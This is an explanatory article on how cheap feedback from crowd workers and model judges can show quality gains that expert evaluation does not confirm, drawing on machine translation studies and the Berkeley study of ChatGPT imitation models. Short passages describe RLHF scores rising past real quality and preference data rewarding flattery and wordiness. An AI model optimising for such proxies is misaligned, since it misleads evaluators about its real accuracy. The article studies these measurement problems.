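# Apparent Quality Gains from Cheap Feedback That Vanish under Expert Evaluation

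## Cheap raters, expert raters and apparent gains

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use judgements of their models' output to check whether a new version is better than the old one and to train the models. Many of these judgements come from other models or from people without special training in the subject of the output, because both are cheap. Sometimes a stricter check then finds that a model these raters judged to be better has improved little or not at all. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), for example, crowd workers rated models trained on ChatGPT's answers as competitive with ChatGPT, but tests with known answers showed that these models had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on most tasks.

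A label is a recorded judgement of one output or a pair of outputs. A cheap label costs little and comes from a crowd worker, an ordinary user or another model. Researchers check cheap labels against reference labels, which are expert verdicts, known answers or test results, such as whether a program runs correctly. An apparent gain is an improvement that appears in cheap labels but is absent or much smaller in reference labels. It is "apparent" only with respect to the quality that the reference label measures. Users may prefer a new version for its tone or layout, and be right that these are better, even though its facts are no more accurate than before.

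### Who produces labels

Crowd workers take short paid tasks through online marketplaces such as Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They are generalist raters, who judge outputs without special training in the subject, but researchers usually screen them. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, recruited native English speakers on Prolific who had at least a bachelor's degree and an approval rating above 99% from earlier jobs. It gave 50 candidates a qualifying test of ten easy comparisons, required nine correct answers, and hired 16 people at $16 an hour. This kind of test selects for careful reading but not for specialist knowledge, such as whether a drug dose is right.

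Ordinary users also produce free labels when they click a thumbs-up or vote between two answers. Their requests are realistic because they ask about things they want to know, but for the same reason they often may not know enough to notice an error in the reply.

A model judge is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of models. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) writes that models became able to do this reliably with the class of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Model judges have not replaced people everywhere. Academic researchers have found that preference data from models performs about as well as human data, Lambert writes, but the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Benchmarks also still need people to write the questions and decide the correct answers.

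Expert raters have professional or advanced training in the subject of the output, and a small industry now recruits them. Mercor, a start-up that supplies contractors to AI companies, hired more than 30,000 people in 2025 and offered dermatologists up to $250 an hour, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertised $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney. For the wider market, *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, from the Swedish business site Dagens PS, gives $12 to $25 an hour for simple tasks and $75 to $200 for licensed professionals. Those figures come from salary data compiled by Mercor, which is itself a vendor. If they are accurate, an hour of expert time costs three to seventeen times as much. The difference per label is probably larger, since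 checking a legal argument takes longer than saying which of two answers reads better. A high fee also does not guarantee an expert's judgement. Mercor's spokeswoman told Mint that the company had caught some contractors using AI to critique the AI.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

A mistaken label used to evaluate a model misleads whoever reads the results, while one used in training can end up in the model's behaviour. The risk is greatest when the same people provide both kinds of label. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early experiment in training on human choices, calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the raters who trained it, because a good result shows only that the model has fitted their judgements, which may not capture what the researchers care about. OpenAI took a partial precaution in *Training language models to follow instructions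 with human feedback* (2022), which describes a forerunner of ChatGPT, by hiring a second group of labelers who had produced none of the training data. That guards against a model that has learned the quirks of particular people, but it would miss an error that both groups tend to make.

Labels are usually pairwise preferences, in which a rater picks the better of two outputs for the same request. This way, the rater does not have to invent a scale and apply it consistently over hundreds of items. But the label omits a lot of information, because it does not record the reason for the choice. Some projects also ask how strong the preference is, but according to Lambert, the most common practice is to reduce these answers to one chosen and one rejected output.

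The win rate is the share of pairwise preferences that a model wins. It depends on the opponent, and a model equal to its opponent would win half the time. How a report counts ties also matters. If raters prefer a new model in 20% of comparisons, prefer its opponent in 30% and call the other 50% equal, a report could truthfully describe the new model as "equal or better" in 70% of cases, although it loses more often than it wins.

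A reward model learns to predict raters' judgements, so that developers can score far more outputs than people could read. It gives each output *y* for a request *x* a number, *r*(*x*, *y*). The standard formula, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out compactly, turns the difference between two such numbers into a probability:

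P(rater prefers *y*₁ to *y*₂) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the raters' choices. The formula does not measure truth, so if raters prefer long answers, longer answers will score higher. Lambert lists several such biases in preference data: wordiness, certain formatting, answers that begin well, and flattery or agreement with what the user already believes.

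Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model to score highly on a reward model or on human ratings. In Lambert's outline, developers start with a model that can already follow requests, collect human preferences, fit a reward model to them, and then adjust the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Because the score is at best a proxy for what the developers want, it can keep rising after quality has stopped improving. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style and preferences that are hard to quantify, and developers now often add a separate stage that rewards answers a program can check. If that description is right, a higher win rate after preference training is by itself weak evidence that a model knows more.

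### How approval can rise without more correct outputs

A little algebra makes the problem exact. Suppose each output is either correct or incorrect and a rater either approves it or does not. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are correct, *s* the rate at which the rater approves correct outputs, and *f* the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that the rater accepts as right. Approved outputs are either correct ones that passed or wrong ones that slipped through, so

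approval = *p*·*s* + (1 − *p*)·*f*

Epidemiologists have long used the same relation to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls it the classical misclassification relationship, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

Suppose a model is right half the time, and a rater approves 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. The approval rate is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60. If the model becomes more fluent and confident without becoming more accurate, and the rater therefore approves 65% of the wrong answers, the approval rate rises to 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.725.

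| What changes | Correct (*p*) | *s* | *f* | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Wrong answers become more convincing | 50% | 0.80 | 0.65 | 72.5% |
| The model really improves | 81.25% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 72.5% |
| Wrong answers become more convincing and more common | 40% | 0.80 | 0.65 | 71% |

Approval alone cannot distinguish a model that has learned nothing from one whose share of correct answers has risen from 50% to 81%. In the last row, approval rises by eleven points even though the model gets worse.

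The relation can run backwards, to recover the share of correct outputs from the approval rate:

*p* = (approval − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

A team can estimate *s* and *f* from a modest set of outputs that have both a cheap label and a reference label, but reusing estimates from an old model on a new one can mislead. With the old *f* of 0.40, the correction would turn 72.5% approval into 81% correct, which enlarges the apparent gain instead of removing it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls this practice shared calibration and shows that it can reverse the sign of a comparison, so that the worse model appears better. The error grows as *s* − *f* shrinks, because the formula divides by that difference. In the example *s* − *f* is 0.4, so an unnoticed shift of 12.5 points in approval becomes an error of 31 points in *p*.

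So *f* depends on both the rater and the kind of wrong answer being rated, and training can change the kinds of wrong answers the model gives.

Cheap raters can make an excellent model look worse than it is. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that approves 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. Its approval rate overstates accuracy when fewer than 75% of answers are correct and understates it above that point, because the correct answers it rejects then outnumber the incorrect ones it approves.

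### Random error and bias

The usual remedy for unreliable labels is to buy more of them. Whether this works depends on the kind of error.

Suppose several raters judge the same wrong answer, and each independently has a 20% chance of accepting it through inattention. A single rater is right 80% of the time, a majority of three about 90% and a majority of nine about 98%. This error is random, so it averages out as labels are added. If the answer is so plausible that each rater has a 60% chance of accepting it, a single rater is right 40% of the time, a majority of three 35% and a majority of nine only 27%. This error is bias, which pushes the labels in the same direction, so adding raters makes the wrong verdict more likely.

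The same holds for averages over a whole test. In the example with 60% approval and 50% correct answers, a sample of 100 labels would put approval at 60%, give or take about ten points. Ten thousand labels would narrow the margin to about one point, which makes the estimate look more trustworthy, but it would still be centred on 60%, ten points above the share of correct answers.

Real labels contain both kinds of error. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI trained a model on people's choices between summaries. On a subset of the data, single labelers agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common choice of three labelers agreed with them 77% of the time. If each labeler's disagreements with the researchers had been independent and equally likely on every item, the second figure would have been about 81%. The gap isn't necessarily due to bias, since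 some pairs of summaries are much harder to tell apart than others, and the researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to read and easy to overrate, because two people who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

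κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives a worked example with two obstetricians who each classified the same 20 fetal heart traces. They agreed on 17 of them (85%), 6 as abnormal and 11 as normal. One called 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%. Two raters who classified traces at random in those proportions would agree 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 52% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.69.

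The correction for chance agreement has the largest effect when nearly all verdicts are the same. Two raters who each approve 95% of outputs at random will agree on more than 90% of them. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* (2026), eight raters applied a checklist to extracts from medical records. They reached 97% agreement on one item, but kappa (in the version for more than two raters) was 0.027.

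Agreement rates from the preference literature should also be corrected for chance. The labelers in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* agreed with one another 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so kappa is about 0.44. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the researchers agreed with their hired labelers on 46% of summary tasks, where guessing would give 25%, so kappa is about 0.28. Part of the gap between 72% and 46% arises because the first task had two options and the second had four.

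Agreement between cheap raters, corrected or not, doesn't prove that they are right, because they can all accept the same confidently stated mistake. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) argues that, for model judges, consistency statistics describe the set of test items and the checklist, and that measuring how often a judge is right requires reference labels.

### Right answers and matters of taste

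The arithmetic above assumes that an output is either right or wrong. That is reasonable for a sum, a date or a program with a set of tests, but not for a poem or a letter of condolence. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* acknowledges that its comparisons had no unambiguous ground truth. An expert's verdict can still serve as the reference label on a question of taste, but a "false positive" then means only that a general reader disagreed with the expert. Many outputs involve both fact and taste. A reply to a worried patient makes claims about a disease, which can be false, and has a tone, which the patient may be able to judge as well as any doctor.

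"Expert evaluation" can also mean either judgment by people, such as translators, physicians or lawyers, or a benchmark with known answers. Gudibande and colleagues, for example, used exam questions, factual questions and programming tasks as their stricter check. A benchmark scores every model against the same key, but it covers only questions whose answers someone could write down in advance. People can assess an open-ended report, but they tire, make mistakes and disagree.

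Some studies use an even weaker standard. Lee and colleagues define a correct response as one that human raters judge correct, and assume that those raters agree or have settled their differences. That is reasonable when the question is how well a model can stand in for human raters. But if the raters are crowd workers, the study's reference labels are the same kind that other studies test.

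## Machine translation judged by crowds and by professional translators

Machine translation researchers compared cheap labels with expert ones years before chatbots were widely used. Their main testing ground is the yearly contest run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), in which developers submit translations of the same texts and the organisers have people rate them. To save money, WMT long relied on crowd workers and participating researchers for these ratings. Early checks supported this practice. In 2009 Chris Callison-Burch found that the combined ratings of bilingual crowd workers were very similar to expert ratings, though his experts were developers of translation systems, not translators. Those checks also predate neural systems, which produce more fluent translations. As Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) point out in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*,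 fluency makes errors harder to spot, so crowds that could judge the older systems might not be able to judge the newer ones.

### Microsoft's claim of human parity

In March 2018 a team at Microsoft claimed to have reached human parity in translating news from Chinese to English. Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) defined parity in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* as no statistically significant difference between the scores people give to machine translations and to human ones. They added that the result might not carry over to other languages or kinds of text, and that the machine would still make mistakes.

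The raters were bilingual crowd workers. They saw one Chinese sentence at a time, without the rest of the article, and used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately an English translation conveyed its meaning. Three workers scored each item. The researchers mixed in deliberately damaged translations and excluded workers who failed to give them lower scores. They also standardised each worker's scores to correct for some workers rating more generously than others.

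The best Microsoft system averaged 69.0 and a professional translation 68.5. The workers could tell good translations from bad, since they gave two commercial online systems only 54 and 56. They also gave 62.1 to another human translation, the 2017 contest's official reference, which contained known errors.

A difference that is too small to be significant may still exist. The team ran six rating campaigns, and in five of them the professional translation had a higher standardised score than the best Microsoft system. Three of the six campaigns used the same sentences and nearly the same workers, so these five results were not independent. But in each of the three campaigns that used fresh sentences, the professional translation scored higher than all three Microsoft systems tested. Microsoft published the translations and every rating, so others could check the claim on the same material.

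### Whole articles, professional raters and original Chinese

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk asked professional translators to choose between the professional translation and the best Microsoft output. The translators had at least three years' experience, and almost 14 on average. All the articles were originally written in Chinese. Some raters saw the Chinese and judged adequacy, or how well the English expressed the meaning of the source, while others saw only the English and judged fluency. Both groups judged isolated sentences and whole articles.

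| Question | What raters saw | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Adequacy | Whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Fluency | Single sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Fluency | Whole articles | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

The professionals had no significant preference between the human and machine translations when judging the adequacy of single sentences, just like Microsoft's crowd workers. In the other three conditions, they significantly preferred the human translation. One article, about a new app, shows why context matters. The human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who sees only one of these sentences has little reason to object to the name.

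Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, compared raters with different training. Two professional translators and three language-technology researchers without translation qualifications ranked a human translation and the outputs of Microsoft's and Google's systems. All the raters saw the sentences in their original order, along with the neighbouring Chinese sentences. On texts originally written in Chinese, both groups ranked the human translation first. The professionals put it 1.05 points ahead of Microsoft's on a scale derived from the rankings, while the non-experts put it 0.38 points ahead, a difference that was not statistically significant. The professionals also agreed with each other more than the non-experts did, though agreement was low in both groups (kappa 0.25 and 0.13).

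With only five raters, it is hard to be sure that training caused the difference. All three non-experts were native Chinese speakers, while one of the two professionals was a native English speaker. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk suspected that native speakers of the source language are more lenient towards literal translations, so native language may explain part of the gap.

Toral and colleagues also found that about half of the test's "Chinese" sentences had begun as English news, which translators had put into Chinese for the WMT contest. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, so these sentences were easier for Microsoft's system to translate back into English. On them, its output scored slightly above the human translation, though not significantly. When Toral and colleagues reanalyzed the ratings by Microsoft's own crowd workers using only the sentences that had begun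 in Chinese, the human translation scored significantly higher. Even cheap raters who looked at one sentence at a time could therefore detect a difference once the easier sentences were removed.

Toral and colleagues also found grammatical errors, omissions and mistranslations in the human translations, and suspected that an inexperienced translator had written them or had edited machine output. In some of their examples, both professionals ranked Microsoft's version above the human one, which counts against the idea that translators simply favour human translations.

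Members of both teams later collaborated on *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020). They ordered a second human translation from another agency, which edited it heavily for fluency. Professionals who compared whole articles did not find this version significantly more adequate than the machine's (50% to 41%), and found it clearly less adequate than the first human translation (27% to 64%). One of the researchers, who did not know which version was which, then checked 150 sentences for errors. At least one error appeared in 81 sentences of the first human translation, 103 of the second and 118 of the machine's. Although the machine did worst, whether a system reaches "human parity" evidently depends a good deal on which human translation it is compared with.

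In 2019 WMT switched to source texts in their original language and let raters see the surrounding document. Läubli and colleagues report that an English-to-Czech system that had outscored a human translation in 2018 scored significantly below one in 2019. Human translations led in standardised scores by 11–22% when raters scored isolated sentences, 24% when they scored sentences in context and 39% when they scored whole documents.

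### Marking errors one by one

A much larger comparison came from Google. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators re-annotate translations from the 2020 WMT contest, from English to German (1,418 segments, most of them a sentence or so long) and from Chinese to English (2,000 segments). They chose ten translations for each language pair, including three by human translators for German and two for English. Three professionals annotated every segment of every translation, producing more than 100,000 annotated segments.

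The annotators used a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). An annotator reads a segment in the context of its document, highlights each error, and gives it a category and a severity. The main categories are accuracy, fluency, terminology, style and locale (conventions such as the format of names and currencies). Each error adds points according to its severity, so lower scores are better. A major error is a real mistake in translation or grammar and adds 5 points. A minor error is a smaller imperfection and adds 1 point, or 0.1 if it only concerns punctuation. A neutral mark records a personal preference and adds nothing. If a segment is too garbled for the annotator to pick out single errors, it gets 25 points, the maximum. A segment with one mistranslated word, one awkward phrase and one misplaced quotation mark would score 5 + 1 + 0.1 = 6.1.

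MQM scores still depend on the rater's judgement. In the Chinese–English task, the strictest rater gave about 1.8 times as many points as the most lenient. To keep such differences from favouring any version, each rater annotated all ten versions of a document without knowing where they came from. The scheme also requires raters to mark a specific fault, which someone else can inspect.

Freitag and colleagues compared the MQM results with three other sets of ratings: WMT's original scores, scores that they collected from crowd workers on a scale of 0 to 6, and scores from a separate group of professionals on the same scale. These are the ranks of some of the versions:

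| Version | WMT 2020 | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **English to German** | | | | |
| Human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human P (paraphrased) | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Tohoku-AIP-NTT | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| **Chinese to English** | | | | |
| Human A | no score | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Human B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
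| DiDi_NLP | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Both groups of professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. In WMT's original ratings, the human translation from Chinese had ranked last of nine. The margins were wide under MQM, where lower scores are better. The best machine translation into German scored 2.02, against 0.75 to 1.41 for the human versions, and the best machine translation from Chinese scored 5.03, against 3.43 and 3.62. Most of the major errors were mistranslated words and phrases. However, human translators more often added things that were not in the source.

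The new ratings also made automatic metrics look better. These programs score a translation, usually by comparing it with a human reference, and researchers judge them by how closely their rankings match human ones. Almost every metric that Freitag and colleagues examined agreed better with the MQM ranking of machine systems than WMT's human raters did. A researcher who used the WMT ratings as the reference would have counted some disagreements as metric errors even though the metrics were closer to the professionals' ratings.

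But the metrics did badly at ranking human translations against machine ones, the comparison that had started the dispute. For English to German, their average rank correlation with MQM (where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation) fell from 0.64 for machine systems alone to 0.12 when human translations were included. For Chinese to English, it fell from 0.44 to 0.16. This is probably because most metrics reward closeness to one reference translation, while a good translator may choose quite different words.

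### Expertise, context and instructions

The WMT and MQM evaluations differed in several ways besides rater expertise, so expertise may not explain the whole difference between their rankings. For translations from Chinese, WMT used crowd workers who never saw the Chinese. They compared each output with a human reference in English, which penalises a correct translation that is worded differently. For translations into German, WMT used a mix of researchers and translators instead of crowd workers. They supplied on average less than half a rating per segment, and they rated different documents for different systems.

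Comparing the two sets of scores on the 0–6 scale is a fairer test of expertise, because the crowd workers and the professionals had the same instructions, saw the source text and could scroll through the whole document. Each segment had three professional ratings and only one from the crowd, but this adds little random error over more than a thousand segments.

For English to German, the crowd gave the best human translation 5.31 and the professionals gave it 5.16. The crowd gave the best machine translation 5.11, while the professionals gave it only 3.95. The crowd scored the human translation 0.15 points higher than the professionals did, and the machine translation 1.16 points higher. This looks more like a high false positive rate for the kind of errors that machines make than like general leniency, which would have raised both scores about equally.

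Even so, the crowd's ranking for this language pair was nearly right. Of the 45 possible pairs among the ten versions, the crowd put 41 in the same order as MQM. WMT's researchers and translators, who were presumably better qualified than the cheap crowd raters, matched MQM on only 29. This may be because they covered the documents sparsely and unevenly, while the crowd covered the whole test. However, the crowd greatly understated how far behind the machines were.

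From Chinese to English, the crowd put only 27 of the 45 pairs in the same order as MQM, where guessing would match 22 or 23. The professionals scored the machine systems close together, between 3.89 and 4.03, so a small bias or a little noise could change their order.

Instructions affected the rankings less than expertise did. Professionals who gave a single score from 0 to 6 ranked the versions in almost the same order as those who marked every error under MQM. The two rankings differed on one pair out of 45 for English to German and on none for Chinese to English. Freitag and colleagues concluded that the simple scale is good enough to rank systems in a contest, and that MQM is worth its cost when two systems are very close. The two methods agreed only moderately on individual segments.

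The paraphrased German translation is harder to explain. Linguists produced it by rewording an existing translation as freely as they could. WMT's raters ranked it last, the crowd fifth and the professionals third. Freitag and colleagues take this as evidence that crowd workers prefer literal translations that are easy to check. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) supports this interpretation, as its crowd workers also marked down human translations that departed from the reference and favoured literal machine output. However, WMT's raters were researchers and translators, and they ranked the paraphrase last, so crowds are not alone in preferring literal translations.

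The evidence is cleanest for the effect of context, because Läubli, Sennrich and Volk varied context while keeping the same kind of professional rater and the same question. Without context, those professionals missed the difference in adequacy between human and machine translations. But context was not enough for the crowd in the Google study, who rated machine translations almost as highly as human ones even though they could read the whole document.

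### Literary translation

Errors in news translation are fairly definite, such as a wrong name or a missing clause. A translated novel also has to keep a voice and a style, so its raters must know both languages and be able to judge literature. In *Large language models effectively leverage document-level context for literary translation*, Karpinska and Iyyer (2023) hired translators to assess passages from fiction in 18 language pairs. The translators spent about 350 hours marking errors and choosing the version they preferred. Karpinska and Iyyer found that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, translated better when given a whole paragraph at once than when it went sentence by sentence, though it still made critical errors.

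Few projects can pay for so much expert time. *Better Literary Translation* (2026) describes the necessary expertise as scarce and costly, and uses models as judges instead. To check the judges, the researchers had four models rank pairs of translation systems, and the models agreed on 88.9% of the rankings. The researchers take this to confirm that the judges detect real differences in quality. But the four models, two of which were versions of Claude, could share a preference for smooth, conventional prose that a literary translator would find flat.

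Literary translation is also a case where ordinary readers may not be misled about quality. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine", but readers still prefer human translations* (2026) states its main finding in its title. A novel is translated for its readers, so their preference is more direct evidence of the translation's quality than a crowd worker's guess about the accuracy of a translated news report. But readers who haven't read the original can't judge how faithful the translation is.

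### WMT's raters in 2025 and 2026

WMT has since adopted much of what its critics asked for. Its raters last scored translations without seeing the source in 2022, and it now employs professionals who work from the source text. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) reports an evaluation of 60 systems. Participants submitted 36 of these, and the other 24 were large language models and popular online services. The source texts were whole documents of several paragraphs. For most language pairs the professionals marked the faulty stretches of text, a method called Error Span Annotation, and for two pairs they used MQM.

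The organisers also made the test harder by choosing more complex texts and selecting for difficulty. Their paper is subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". Better raters help little if nearly every system translates the test well, because they have few errors to find.

Before the human ratings were ready, the organisers published a provisional ranking based on automatic metrics. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that it might favour systems that use re-ranking, which produce several candidate translations and submit the one that scores best on an automatic measure. If the evaluation uses a similar measure, a high score partly reflects this selection and may not mean that the translations are better. The organisers said that human evaluation was more reliable and would replace the provisional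 ranking.

For 2026, WMT (2026) planned to have people judge every submitted system except obviously bad ones, instead of dropping weaker entries based on automatic scores. Raters were to use a contrastive format, which *Contrastive ESA* (2026) describes as evaluating multiple translations at once. These human scores also serve as the reference label in a companion contest for automatic evaluators. According to WMT, any reference translations in that contest are machine output that people have corrected or that software has selected and reviewed. That is cheaper than commissioning new translations, but Toral and colleagues had advised having experienced professionals translate test sets from scratch.

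*Hy-MT3* (2026), a paper on a family of translation models, cites the results of the companion contest, which carry the subtitle "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators". This means small, freely available models can now compete with other automatic evaluators at predicting human scores for translations.

The margins from 2018 and 2021 don't apply to today's models. The Microsoft system gave one app three names because it translated one sentence at a time, whereas a current language model can process the whole article.

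## Models trained to imitate ChatGPT

Translation raters can check each output against a source text, but people who compare chatbots' answers usually have no such reference, so they must rely on what they already know or look things up. In early 2023 several research groups claimed that small, cheap models had nearly caught up with ChatGPT, and much of their evidence came from cheap labels.

Developers made imitation models by fine-tuning a freely available base model, or training it further, on the outputs of a stronger model, usually another company's. The base was often LLaMA, which Meta had trained on about a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of public text. The blog post *Vicuna* (Vicuna Team, 2023) compares the costs of two such models. Stanford trained Alpaca on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model, which cost $500 to collect, and the training cost another $100. Vicuna was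 trained on 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had posted on the website ShareGPT, and training its larger version cost about $300.

### Vicuna's "90%"

The Vicuna Team claimed that its model had reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality. The team had GPT-4 write 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories, then compare the two models' answers to each question and score each answer out of 10. Vicuna's total was 638, or 92% of ChatGPT's 693.

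This kind of percentage is hard to interpret. The original LLaMA, which had no training in following instructions, scored 513, or 74% of ChatGPT's total, so large differences between models produced small differences in score. Vicuna's total also depended on which model it was compared with, ranging from 638 against ChatGPT to 704 against Alpaca. By the same scores, GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as equal to or better than ChatGPT's on only 45% of the questions.

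The Vicuna Team called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging mathematics and code and that Vicuna could get facts wrong. People repeated the number more widely than these caveats. According to Gudibande and colleagues, claims like Vicuna's convinced many people in the technology industry that the leading AI companies would soon have no competitive advantage.

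### How the Berkeley study worked

Gudibande and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley tested whether imitation really worked that well. Seven of the eight researchers had released their own imitation model, Koala, that year.

The researchers built two datasets. ShareGPT-Mix, for imitating ChatGPT broadly, combined about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from an existing research collection and 10,000 exchanges from public channels on the chat service Discord. NQ-synthetic was for imitating ChatGPT only at answering short factual questions like those in Natural Questions, a benchmark about the kind of facts found in Wikipedia. The researchers started with ten real questions and their answers, including one that asked for the name of the bird in *The Lion King*. They showed ChatGPT five of these at a time and had it write 6,000 more.

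They then fine-tuned the base models GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and LLaMA, in versions with 7 billion and 13 billion. They also varied the amount of imitation data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens to see whether more data helped.

Seventy-one Mechanical Turk workers, paid about $15 an hour, compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new requests. All the workers lived in English-speaking countries and had approval ratings of at least 95% from 100 or more earlier tasks. They did not know which model had written which answer, and they could rate the two as equal. Three workers rated each pair, and the majority decided the result. The researchers left out requests for code because they did not think crowd workers could review it reliably. The ratings cost about $5,000 in total.

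### High ratings and flat test scores

The workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. That figure counts ties, so the workers may have preferred ChatGPT's answers more often than the imitation models'. Still, the result seemed to confirm what Vicuna's developers had claimed, and the researchers write that the quality of the answers surprised them too.

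They then ran three tests with known answers: Natural Questions, the multiple-choice exam questions of MMLU, and the programming tasks of HumanEval. Training on ShareGPT-Mix did not improve the models on any of them, however much of it they used. These are the scores on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT got 31% right:

| Imitation data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17% | 20% |
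| ShareGPT-Mix | 10% | 15% |
| NQ-synthetic | 22% | 27% |

The drop from 17% to 10% could reflect how the model phrased its answers rather than forgotten facts. Natural Questions gives credit only for an exact match with the expected answer, and a model that has learned to chat may put the right answer inside a longer sentence. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the drop to a tension between conversational training data and this kind of test. (Their paper is inconsistent about whether the models were given three worked examples first or none, which would affect how well they kept to the format.) But wordiness can hardly explain why the models made no progress on MMLU, which is multiple choice.

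Imitating ChatGPT on a single task worked much better. After training on 6,000 short examples, the 7B model gained 5 of the 14 points by which it had trailed ChatGPT, and the 13B model gained 7 of 11. The researchers conclude that copying one specific behaviour is far more feasible than copying everything ChatGPT can do. The training questions are unlikely to contain many of the test's answers, so part of the gain probably came from learning to answer such questions briefly, using facts that LLaMA already held.

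### What the workers may have been rewarding

To find out why the ratings and the tests disagreed, Gudibande and colleagues measured how closely the models' answers matched the form of ChatGPT's. For comparison, they had ChatGPT answer the same requests a second time, which shows roughly how similar a perfect imitator's answers would be.

| Measure | LLaMA | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
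|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list where ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Has a summary paragraph where ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The tone changed completely within the first 20 million tokens, and the layout was close to ChatGPT's by 150 million. The paper gives the example of a question about two reinforcement learning algorithms, REINFORCE and actor-critic. ChatGPT and the imitation model both gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but the researchers judged the imitation model's answer to be completely wrong. For example, it described standard REINFORCE as using a separate critic for each action, when standard REINFORCE has no critic. A Mechanical Turk worker would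 need to have studied machine learning to notice the error.

This looks like the case in which approval rises because wrong answers have become more convincing, but the study did not measure that directly. It judged correctness against benchmark answers, and no expert checked the 255 pairs of answers that the workers had rated, so it does not establish how often the workers accepted false statements. The benchmarks also covered different tasks from the ones the workers rated. A birthday message or a list of names for a café contains little that could be factually wrong, and an imitation model might deserve its rating on requests like these. Gudibande and colleagues recommend that future evaluations use experts and harder questions.

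The workers' ratings still had some value. They levelled off as the amount of imitation data grew but rose with the size of the base model, and the benchmarks showed much the same pattern. Google's crowd workers had also ranked the German translations in nearly the right order.

The researchers also had GPT-4 compare the answers, using the Vicuna Team's procedure. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowdworkers' but favored ChatGPT slightly more. Adding a second kind of cheap label therefore did not expose the problem.

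### Why imitation added so little knowledge

Gudibande and colleagues argue that a language model gets nearly all its knowledge from its original training, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it to draw on that knowledge. This is plausible because LLaMA was originally trained on a trillion tokens, about 6,700 times as many as the largest imitation dataset contained.

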